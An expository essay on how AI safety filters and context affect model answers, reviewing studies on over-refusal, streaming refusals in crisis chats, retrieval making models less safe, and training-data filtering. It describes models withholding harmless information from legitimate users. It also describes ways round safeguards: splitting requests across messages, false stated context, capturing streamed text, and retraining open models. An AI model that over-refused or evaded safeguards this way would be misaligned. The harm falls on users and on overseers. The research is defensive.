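A good reply to someone with suicidal thoughts may have to mention suicide before giving a crisis line's number. A filter that reacts to the topic can therefore remove the number.

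When a safety system suddenly ends an emotional conversation, the stop itself may also cause psychological harm. Ni and Yang (2025) call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They argue by analogy with therapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment and may be worst for patients who have been rejected before. They worry that users will feel ashamed and stop seeking help from both people and chatbots. The analogy is plausible, but Ni and Yang illustrate their theory with only one anonymous social media post and call for studies to test it.

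For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most found the safety measures disruptive, and some felt rejected when they needed help. An 18-year-old compared it to losing "your last chance to talk to people". Another participant started to avoid subjects that might trigger a flag, which could make a later crisis harder to detect. However, the participants were mostly describing scripted warnings and referrals to professionals. A reply that breaks off mid-sentence might feel worse, but these interviews can't show that.

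Current models rarely seem to end such conversations themselves. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended such help at first. After the user declined it, 14 of the 17 offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies.

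Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through a developer interface, without the extra filters that a consumer app may add, so their results can't show how often those filters interrupt people. About 1% of all replies contained no text, which would have left a person in crisis without an answer. A filter or a technical failure could have caused these empty replies.

Keeping the conversation going also has risks. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was keeping the user from seeking it. No real people took part in the study, and Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kind of continued conversation best leads people to get help.

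An interruption can do more harm if the model also loses the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that after a classifier stops an answer, they must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the stop, or clear the conversation. The sample code clears everything, so in a support chat the model would continue without anything the person had confided. This may be rare, because the categories Anthropic names for these classifiers concern things like cyberattacks and biological weapons, with only a general category for other harms. Anthropic also advises developers to write a friendly message for the user, which the classifier doesn't supply.

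### Removing a page and cutting a sentence

A search filter usually removes whole documents. If Google drops one of ten pages about paracetamol, the other nine remain complete, so an NHS page among them still has its advice about liver disease. Google also filters the list before displaying it, so the user doesn't see a result disappear.

Removing a page from search results can keep someone from seeing a warning. For example, a delisted news article might have been the only report of a builder's fraud conviction. But a customer may still find the article by searching for something other than the builder's name.

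Snippets, the short extracts shown with search results, are a better test of the contrast. A snippet from the NHS page could end after "eight tablets in 24 hours" and leave out the people for whom that is unsafe. A screenshot widely shared in October 2021 showed a worse example. When someone searched for what to do after a seizure, Google displayed an extract that listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The extract came from a University of Utah health page that listed these as things *not* to do.

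Search engines can therefore omit a warning too, even when no filter flags anything, but this mistake is easier to prevent and repair. Google's software had the complete page when it chose the extract, so it could have checked whether the extract kept the page's meaning. The reader could open the page and find the missing words. Google can correct a bad extract, and publishers can mark passages that must not appear in snippets.

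When a filter stops a language model partway through an answer, the rest of the answer usually doesn't exist. The user can ask again, but the new answer may stop in the same place or, for some other reason, omit a warning that would have come later in the first one. An answer that stops at the end of a sentence can also look finished, whereas a search snippet often ends in dots that show there is more to read.

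### Is the speed worth it?

The main argument for showing text early is that most answers are harmless and checking delays all of them. In *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, pranav_pratik (2025) asserts that waiting for a full answer feels slow and breaks engagement. Many users would probably agree, but how much this matters depends on the length of the delay.

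If d is the delay per answer, b the base rate and r the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, then

total waiting per harmful answer caught = d / (b·r)

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier flags 90% of those, it catches one harmful answer in about every 1,100 answers. If users had to wait 20 seconds for each complete answer, they would wait a combined 6.2 hours for each harmful answer caught. Holding back one sentence at a time would delay each answer by only about 0.44 seconds, or a combined eight minutes across about 1,100 users. The delay is therefore a good argument against checking only complete answers, but a weak one against a short buffer.

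A few seconds' exposure does the most harm when the dangerous part is short, such as a wrong dose, a home address or a password. A reader can photograph a short false accusation before it disappears, and a graphic description of self-harm can upset or influence someone on the first reading. Long technical instructions are less of a problem if a person has only five seconds to read them.

An attacker can use a simple program to save everything the service sends, so they don't need to read the text before it is deleted from the screen. One of Anthropic's testers was helped by a software error that let through at most 128 tokens after an answer was flagged. Azure's limit of 1,000 characters allows about twice as much, and an attacker can collect more by sending many requests.

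Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because Microsoft gives no evidence about what users remember from text that appears briefly, which is the main thing a developer would need to know if that text gave a wrong dose of paracetamol.

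### Commands that run at once

A computer may run a generated command as soon as it arrives, and deleting the command from the screen won't undo its effects. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug, by contrast, does no harm until someone takes that dose.

Part of a command can also be more dangerous than the whole. The database command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2015` deletes orders from before 2015. If a filter stops the stream after `orders`, the remaining text is still a valid command, but it deletes every order.

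AI agents, which are models that act through other software, often send commands in a structured format called JSON. A program can usually recognise an unfinished JSON object by its missing closing bracket. By default, Anthropic's interface holds back each value in a command until it has checked the format. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes a faster option that skips this check, and warns that the resulting command may be incomplete or invalid, in which case the developer can't run it.

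A correctly formatted command can still be harmful, so its content needs checking too. Microsoft offers a separate check, still in preview, on the action and data an agent proposes to send to a tool. Developers have to include this check in the agent's settings. If those settings cover only the user's messages and the final answer, harmful commands can reach a tool unchecked.

The safest way to handle commands is to wait for the complete text, check it and only then run it. Waiting usually has little downside, because a program can rarely do anything useful with half a command.

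## How context changes what a text means

Even when a filter waits for the complete text, the text alone may not be enough to determine whether it is harmful. "Take one or two 500 mg tablets, and no more than eight in 24 hours" matches the NHS advice for adults, but it can be dangerous in some contexts. Four kinds of context matter.

| Kind of context | The sentence is fine | The same sentence is dangerous |
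|---|---|---|
| The request | "How much paracetamol can I take?" | "How much paracetamol can I give my four-year-old?" |
| The earlier conversation | The user has mentioned only a headache | Ten messages ago, the user mentioned taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol |
| The person asking | A healthy adult who weighs 70 kg | An adult with liver disease who hasn't mentioned it |
| The service | A pharmacy's website | An app for cat owners, since paracetamol can kill a cat |

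An exchange classifier receives the request, and engineers can also give it the earlier conversation. The company can describe its service in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Facts about the user are the hardest to get because they may not appear in any text.

### What a web page brings with it

A web page supplies some of its own context. Someone who finds the adult dose of paracetamol on the NHS site can see the page's title, "Paracetamol for adults", who published it and when it was last reviewed. A parent looking for a child's dose has a good chance of noticing that this is the wrong page. A generated answer has none of these details unless the model writes them. It appears under the chat service's name, and readers may trust it as much as they trust the service, although nobody there has read it.

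Search engines also add their own context when they filter. SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, starts with a judgement about the page. According to Google's *SafeSearch and your website*, software looks for nudity, gore and other explicit material, using signals such as the words on the page and in links. Publishers can help by tagging their explicit pages as adult. If they mix explicit and ordinary pages, Google may treat the whole site as explicit.

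A page's label affects a user only if the query would otherwise bring up the page and the user's setting calls for filtering. Google offers three settings: Filter, Blur and Off. Filter is the default for signed-in children under 13 with supervised accounts, and Google announced plans in *Helping families search safer online* to extend this default to all users under 18.

The label ignores the publisher's purpose, so a page with nudity counts as explicit even if the picture illustrates a medical procedure. A medical student can still find the page by turning the filter off. Google can therefore judge the page slowly, without knowing who will search for it, and needs only the query and one setting from the user. Mistakes can last a long time, though, because Google's classifiers may need two or three months to process a publisher's changes, and the publisher can ask for a review only after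 that.

### Can a model know what its text is for?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a language model usually lacks the context it would need to prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

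1. Whether a text does harm often depends on how someone uses it. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do.
2. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and the model writing the email never receives that page.
3. A criminal decides what to tell the model and can leave out anything suspicious.
4. The model therefore can't separate phishing from ordinary email. It can refuse to write both or agree to write both.
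5. Defences against misuse should therefore sit mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

They make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading framing afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions to the first premise. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, and so, in their view, is memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still think it reasonable for companies to refuse all nude images, because honest users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write any emails. So a rule inside the model can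 be worthwhile even when the model lacks the deciding fact, provided that users lose little when harmless requests are refused. The biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 involves a similar tradeoff.

The argument is also most open to dispute in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most steps towards a biological weapon involve general laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. Anthropic's researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Because making such a weapon takes many steps, they reasoned that a filter that blocks many of them could be enough to stop an untrained person.

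Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that training models to refuse is useless, only that defences against misuse must be *primarily* outside the model.

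Researchers who train models to judge context mostly challenge the fourth premise. *FalseReject* (2025) describes training responses that distinguish the safe reading of an ambiguous request from the unsafe one, then answer the safe one in detail. This gives the model an option besides refusing and complying. The method works when the two readings call for different answers, so it doesn't help with phishing, where the criminal and the honest office worker want the same email.

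*Context Reasoner* (2025) takes its method from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five factors: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. A hospital may share anonymised patient records with researchers if the patients consent, but sending the same records to an advertiser would break the rules. The method extends this scheme from privacy to safety and trains models to reason through the five factors. But the model needs facts about each factor, and a criminal can supply false ones.

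Reading a model's activations doesn't avoid the second premise either. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives the example of a malicious program that one person analyses during an authorised investigation and another adapts for an attack. The two requests can share nearly all their technical vocabulary. A probe receives a representation of the request, which contains no independent proof of what the person intends or has permission to do.

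Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong when users have a reason to hide their purpose. It is much weaker for the parent in the first table, who wants the right dose and would gladly give the child's age if the model asked. Their argument does not cover reliance on bad medical advice.

### People's judgements with and without context

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a stated context changes people's views. They took 450 requests that looked harmful and wrote two contexts for each, one meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe. The contexts followed the categories of contextual integrity, such as who was asking and who would receive the answer. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, for roughly 19,000 judgements in all. Many earlier tests had relied on a majority vote among a few people.

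Context had a large effect on the judgements. If it had no effect, the chance of seeing such a difference would be below one in 10,000. Sun and colleagues also compared the human verdicts with those of language models. Commercial models' verdicts differed from people's most noticeably in the safe contexts, where the models tended to be too strict.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven models from 2023 and 2024 had overall agreement with people's verdicts ranging from 77.8% for GPT-4o to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those verdicts had always followed the intended context, a model that ignored context would have agreed with them exactly half the time, so even the weakest of the seven seems to have used context considerably. But the researchers wrote out the relevant facts in full, which real users rarely do.

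### The person and the service

In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when facts about the user are missing. In one example, a user asks, "How can I get in shape for a big event?" and a model suggests exercise and a moderate cut in calories. That advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

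In one study, researchers collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with and without a client's profile. The answers averaged about 5 without a profile, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients.

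In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. With five facts, the average score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. Users' reluctance to share information doesn't seem to be the main problem. When 100 regular users per topic ranked the facts they would be likely to mention, an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions were also in the professionals' top five.

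The size of the gap is uncertain because no human experts checked the scores, and a judge may mark down almost any advice when told that the person is isolated and ill. But the gap was in the same direction for all three models and both subjects, and it fits the paracetamol case, where a correct general answer is wrong for a few people.

A service can describe itself more easily than it can describe its users, but a classifier may not adjust its verdicts much to fit that description. A newsroom may need accounts of violence that a general chatbot would restrict, and a children's service may need stricter rules than either. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models written safety rules and asked them to classify texts. Some of the rules differed from the usual ones, including a set that made any mention of self-harm safe and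 any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a collection in four languages, the changed rules should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models altered about 5%.

The models could follow the rules better than this suggests. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" while keeping the same definitions more than doubled the number of changes the models made. Training has apparently tied the word "unsafe" to a particular set of topics, and a new definition only partly overrides that association. The models more readily used context that filled a gap in their knowledge. On requests with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised their average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%.

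Instructions to the model that writes the answers have a similar weakness. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. This is like moving a classifier's threshold without improving its scores. A children's service that tells its model to be careful may mostly get more refusals, including of harmless homework questions.

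### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Someone who types "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this request to illustrate over-refusal, in which a model trained to reject harmful requests also rejects harmless ones that resemble them. A search engine is less likely to mishandle the request because the pages that match the whole phrase are about programming.

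Tests of over-refusal need harmful requests as well as safe ones, or a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The main test in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe requests with alarming words and 240 unsafe ones. Another version uses longer conversations.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recover after misreading a user. The researchers took 398 requests that sounded harmful and gave each a harmless purpose adapted from CASE-Bench. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. For each request, they counted how many items the model supplied from a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the real purpose. A separate model rated every reply for harm from 1 to 5,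 with 4 or more counting as harmful.

The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the share of conversations with a harmful reply.

| Model | Checklist met by first reply | Met when the request included the purpose | Met over a conversation with clarification | Harmful first reply | Harmful reply at any point, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
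| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |

The first two percentages in each row show how much the misreading reduced the share of the checklist that was met. GPT-5.4 met twice as much of the checklist when the user gave the purpose at the start, so it had the information but withheld it otherwise.

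When the user explained the purpose during a conversation, the 14 models met 37% to 75% of the checklist, compared with 15% to 50% in conversations of the same lengths in which the user never explained it. This is a better comparison than the one Zheng and colleagues stress, in which 13 of the 14 models supplied more checklist items over a conversation than in a single reply to a request that included the purpose. The conversation score counts an item if any reply contains it, so several replies have an advantage over one.

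How users responded to a refusal also mattered. When a user explained the purpose without repeating the request, the model's replies met 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than its average reply. When a user merely argued, replies met 7.1 points less than average and were no safer. After remarks such as "I see, okay", they met 16.1 points less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become warier of users who disengage, but a simpler explanation is that such remarks don't ask for anything.

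### Harm spread over several messages

The last column of the table is worrying because every simulated user had a harmless purpose. Part of the rise comes from counting the worst reply in each conversation, since more replies give more chances of a bad one. Average harm scores also rose when users explained nothing, though by less. The rest of the rise is probably because details that help a marketing student can also help an impersonator.

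An initial refusal gave little lasting protection. Conversations with clarification ended with similar average harm scores, between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model first refused outright or answered most of the question. A test that stops after the first reply would make the refusing model look much safer.

A person may divide a harmful project into ordinary questions that many honest people also ask, so that the harm can't be found in any single message. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 has a harmful purpose, and each of six questions is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. A filter that judges each question separately will estimate the risk at 0.03% every time. If the questions are independent evidence, the six together multiply the odds by 3^6, or 729, which raises the risk to about 6.8%. That is high enough to justify a closer check, although 93% of such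 conversations would still be innocent. Questions on one subject tend to occur together, so six would usually be weaker evidence than this.

The same problem can arise within one long message. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models in which researchers scatter the parts of a harmful request through as many as 64,000 tokens of text, then add a neutral question that the model can answer only by combining the parts. For comparison, the models also receive the harmful request stated openly. A filter that looks for a forbidden sentence will find none in the scattered version, because the model puts the request together only as it processes the text.

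### When the stated context is false

*CASE-Bench* shows how people judge a request if its context is true. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) notes that the test assumes verified and reliable context. Zheng and colleagues likewise gave every user a harmless purpose, so their results don't measure how often a liar would succeed with the same explanation. Dishonest users would presumably start with the explanations that helped honest users most.

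How much a claim should count depends on who makes it. Let b be the share of people asking a certain question who have a harmful purpose, m the share of them who say they are nurses, and h the share of harmless askers who say so. Among people who make the claim, the share with a harmful purpose is

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·h)

Suppose b, the risk before considering the claim, is 1%. If both groups make the claim equally often, the risk stays at 1% and the claim provides no evidence. If 90% of the harmful group and 30% of the harmless group make it, the risk rises to 2.9%, so the claim should make a filter slightly stricter. But if the service checks staff logins and only 1% of the harmful group can get past the check, the risk falls to about 0.03%.

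A hospital can run such a check on its own staff, but a public chatbot usually can't. *DEPUTYBENCH* applies the idea to AI agents in business software. It keeps the request the same and either changes the permissions in the company's records or hides the record that would decide the matter. An agent that relies on the wording of the request will make the same decision every time, even when the records show that the action isn't permitted.

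### The price of knowing more

A filter that uses more context needs more private data. Kempermann and colleagues' profiles each contained 14 facts, including income and debts. A classifier that judges one exchange can discard it afterwards, but to recognise a project spread over several weeks, a service has to keep the conversations or a summary of them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour reviewing whole accounts because hundreds of requests reveal more about someone's purpose than one does. They also reveal more about users' health and finances, including those of the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

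When users are honest, asking them a question often works better than storing their history. Before answering a question about paracetamol, a system can ask "Is this for an adult or a child?" and learn the one fact it needs, with only a short delay. This doesn't work against deliberate misuse, because someone with a harmful purpose will give whichever answer suits them. In those cases, it is much harder for companies to avoid choosing between privacy and detection.

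A few kinds of content are unacceptable whatever their purpose. Sun and colleagues labelled requests in their category of child-related crimes unsafe in both contexts. They applied this label by rule, following the older benchmark that supplied the requests, so it isn't a finding about public opinion. Google also bans child sexual abuse material outright instead of leaving it to a user's SafeSearch setting. A filter may still need context to recognise the material, because a character's age in a long generated story may appear only in the first message.

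## Safe documents can still produce an unsafe answer

A pharmacy's chatbot can give unsafe answers even when it uses only safe documents. The pharmacy could use retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind AI Overviews, and load the system with a few hundred leaflets that its pharmacists have checked. Staff could check each leaflet once and reuse the result, as search engines do with web pages, but they would still need to judge the chatbot's answers.

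The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Suppose one leaflet allows up to 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day as tablets, and another allows the same amount in a cold remedy. A customer asks whether she can take both, and the model replies that she can if she follows each leaflet's directions. Every number comes from a checked leaflet, but the combined maximum is twice the safe daily limit. Leaflets normally warn against combining paracetamol products, but a summary can omit the warning, as AI Overviews did with the liver-test ranges.

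A model given only safe documents may still draw on what it learned from the web in training, so its answer can include unsafe material that the documents don't contain. Whether a document is safe also depends on the question. An encyclopedia article about a famous computer virus is harmless when someone asks about the virus's history, but it could contribute to an unsafe answer when someone asks how to write a virus.

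### Eleven models and 20 million paragraphs

Bloomberg researchers An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this argument in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* by putting 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. They split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and retrieved the five that best matched the words of each question. Each model answered first without documents, then with an instruction to use only the five paragraphs, and then with permission to add its own knowledge. The researchers used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to determine whether the answers were unsafe.

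Eight of the 11 models became much less safe when they were given documents. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (roughly 17) without documents and 9.2% (roughly 514) with them. It was unsafe in seven of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing it to add its own knowledge made almost no difference, which suggests that the instruction to use only the documents had little effect.

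Unsafe documents explain only a small part of the increase. For 94.7% of the questions, the researchers found nothing unsafe in any of the five paragraphs. The table shows how often seven of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
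| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B is a weighted average of its last two figures:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

A perfect document filter would leave only safe paragraphs. If the model then treated all the questions alike, its rate of unsafe answers would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%, which is still about 26 times the rate without documents.

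### How harmless paragraphs led to harmful answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe paragraphs and found two mechanisms. Sometimes the model repurposed harmless facts. It turned a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. It also used an explanation of why people deny climate change and how to respond to them to write a speech denying climate change. In other cases, the model added facts from its own training, although its instructions ruled this out.

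The researchers also measured how far the models relied on their own knowledge when answering harmless questions. They chose 445 questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, then replaced those paragraphs with irrelevant ones. A model that used only the documents should get every question wrong. Phi-3-Medium still got 28.8% right, and Llama-2-70B got 21.1%. Llama-3-8B got only 0.3%, so it kept closely to its documents on harmless questions. Its 7.9% rate of unsafe answers is therefore more surprising, and a model that keeps to its documents in an ordinary test is not necessarily safe.

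An and colleagues suspect the cause lies in safety training. Engineers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that users ask directly, and the refusals may not carry over to a different task such as summarising documents. The researchers didn't test this explanation by examining the models' internals. They found that a single document could noticeably change a model's behaviour, and adding more documents generally made the behaviour worse.

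Three models barely changed, each for a different reason. Zephyr-7B was already so unsafe that documents made little difference. Gemma-7B looked safe because it was bad at the task. It refused 22% of the 445 harmless questions, even though the paragraphs it was given contained the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only success of the three. It had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions (77.8%) and rarely gave an unsafe answer unless a document was unsafe.

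### How far to trust the judge

All these rates depend on a classifier, whose errors may differ with and without documents. A plain refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but a summary of five paragraphs about malware gives the classifier more to misread, so some of the increase could be false positives.

Judging the documents was harder still, because Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on models' answers. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as unsafe only if a second model agreed. This rule reduces false positives but probably labels some unsafe paragraphs safe. If it missed as many unsafe sets of paragraphs as it found, and these were just as harmful, the rate for Llama-3-8B with truly safe documents would be about 6.5% instead of 7.9%. Errors would have to be far more common than that to erase the difference from 0.3%.

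Some of the categories are also debatable, such as tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. The researchers concede that a system built on a collection of statutes might reasonably answer legal questions.

Different classifiers can flag very different shares of the same answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three classifiers. LlamaGuard flagged 24% of answers about cyberattacks, while ShieldGemma flagged 4%. On chemical weapons, LlamaGuard flagged 16% and ShieldGemma 33%. The broad trends were similar with all three classifiers, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

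### Do newer models behave better?

The Bloomberg models date from 2024 or earlier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five mostly newer open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search. Some sets contained the answer, some covered the same topic without containing it, and some were irrelevant. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so lower is safer.

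| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Same topic, no answer | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The second column of figures casts doubt on the premise that the documents are safe. Most people would call Wikipedia fairly safe, but the researchers generated 987 harmful questions that it can answer. Pharmacy staff can read a few hundred leaflets with such questions in mind, but nobody can read 20 million paragraphs that way.

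In the next column, three of the five models gave fewer correct harmful answers with documents on the topic than with none, often because they replied that the documents lacked the information. When the classifiers rated harm instead of correctness, only Qwen's answers became clearly more harmful. Without documents, it refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent. With documents on the topic, it replied that they didn't contain the answer, then supplied one from memory.

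Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a larger effect in eight open models. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and sorted them by whether they discouraged the harmful act or helped with it. Another model scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with the most helpful pages. Pages that discouraged the act still raised the average to 2.25. In one case, a page telling fire wardens how to respond to a bomb threat led a model to write such a threat, which it had refused to do without the page.

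The harmful details were often missing from the page, so the model probably supplied them itself. When the researchers hid the topic's keywords, the model went back to refusing. Pages on unrelated subjects lowered the average score slightly, to 1.72.

These results, and the low figures for irrelevant documents in the table above, conflict with an earlier conclusion. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that five models refused fewer harmful requests once they could search Wikipedia or the web. It concluded that this effect was largely unrelated to what the models retrieved, because it didn't depend on how deep or accurate the search was. The later studies suggest that the topic of the retrieved documents matters a good deal.

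The two 2026 studies of open models agree more closely than their averages suggest. In both, Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe when given pages that were on topic but didn't help with the harm, and Gemma-3-12B did not. Half of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family, which probably raised their average.

Most commercial models changed less. With pages that discouraged the harmful act, the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model rose by less than 0.1, although Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 0.61. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real users' questions. The share of answers with practical detail that could enable harm was 4.7% without web search and 4.4% with it. Only the Gemini model made significantly fewer factual errors with search. These were ordinary questions, so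 the results don't show what a malicious user could obtain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their test because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

### Filtering before training

If models add dangerous facts from memory, engineers can try to keep those facts out of the training data. To test how well this works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, each on 550 billion tokens. They removed biology that experts use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

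Their filter worked in stages. A language model first listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on these topics. Software then searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. In the last stage of training, this cruder filter removed 9.4% of the documents, compared with 5.0% when the classifier was applied as the final step, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents it removed.

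The filtered models lost most of the knowledge the researchers wanted to remove. They did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no noticeable decline in 53 subjects outside the filtered area or in tests of common sense and reading.

The filtered models had their greatest advantage when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, probably because an attacker has to teach the model the subject, not just get it to use what it already knows.

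A document is sometimes too large a unit to filter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

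Removing a subject also makes a model worse at answering harmless questions about it. The token-filtered model's answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often, so it would be useless for questions about paracetamol. A company can accept that loss only for subjects that few honest users need.

### When the missing fact is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use a fact that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. A search tool can therefore supply information that was filtered out of the training data.

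Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it did stop models from using the abstracts. But none of the safeguards, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can retrieve such a paper could also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is reassuring when the attacker needs only a simple fact, but less so for a long project in which the model also explains and combines what it finds.

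### Facts that no document contains

A model can also learn a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment that trained a model on distances between known cities and one unnamed city. For example, one document might put the unnamed city about 340 km from London, another 880 km from Berlin and a third 1,050 km from Madrid. Each distance is harmless alone, and a filter that searches for "Paris" would find nothing, but only one major city fits all three. The model in the experiment could name Paris and answer other questions about it.

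Models did the same in other tasks. Models trained on the results of single coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. Those trained on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could describe the rule f and compute its inverse. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

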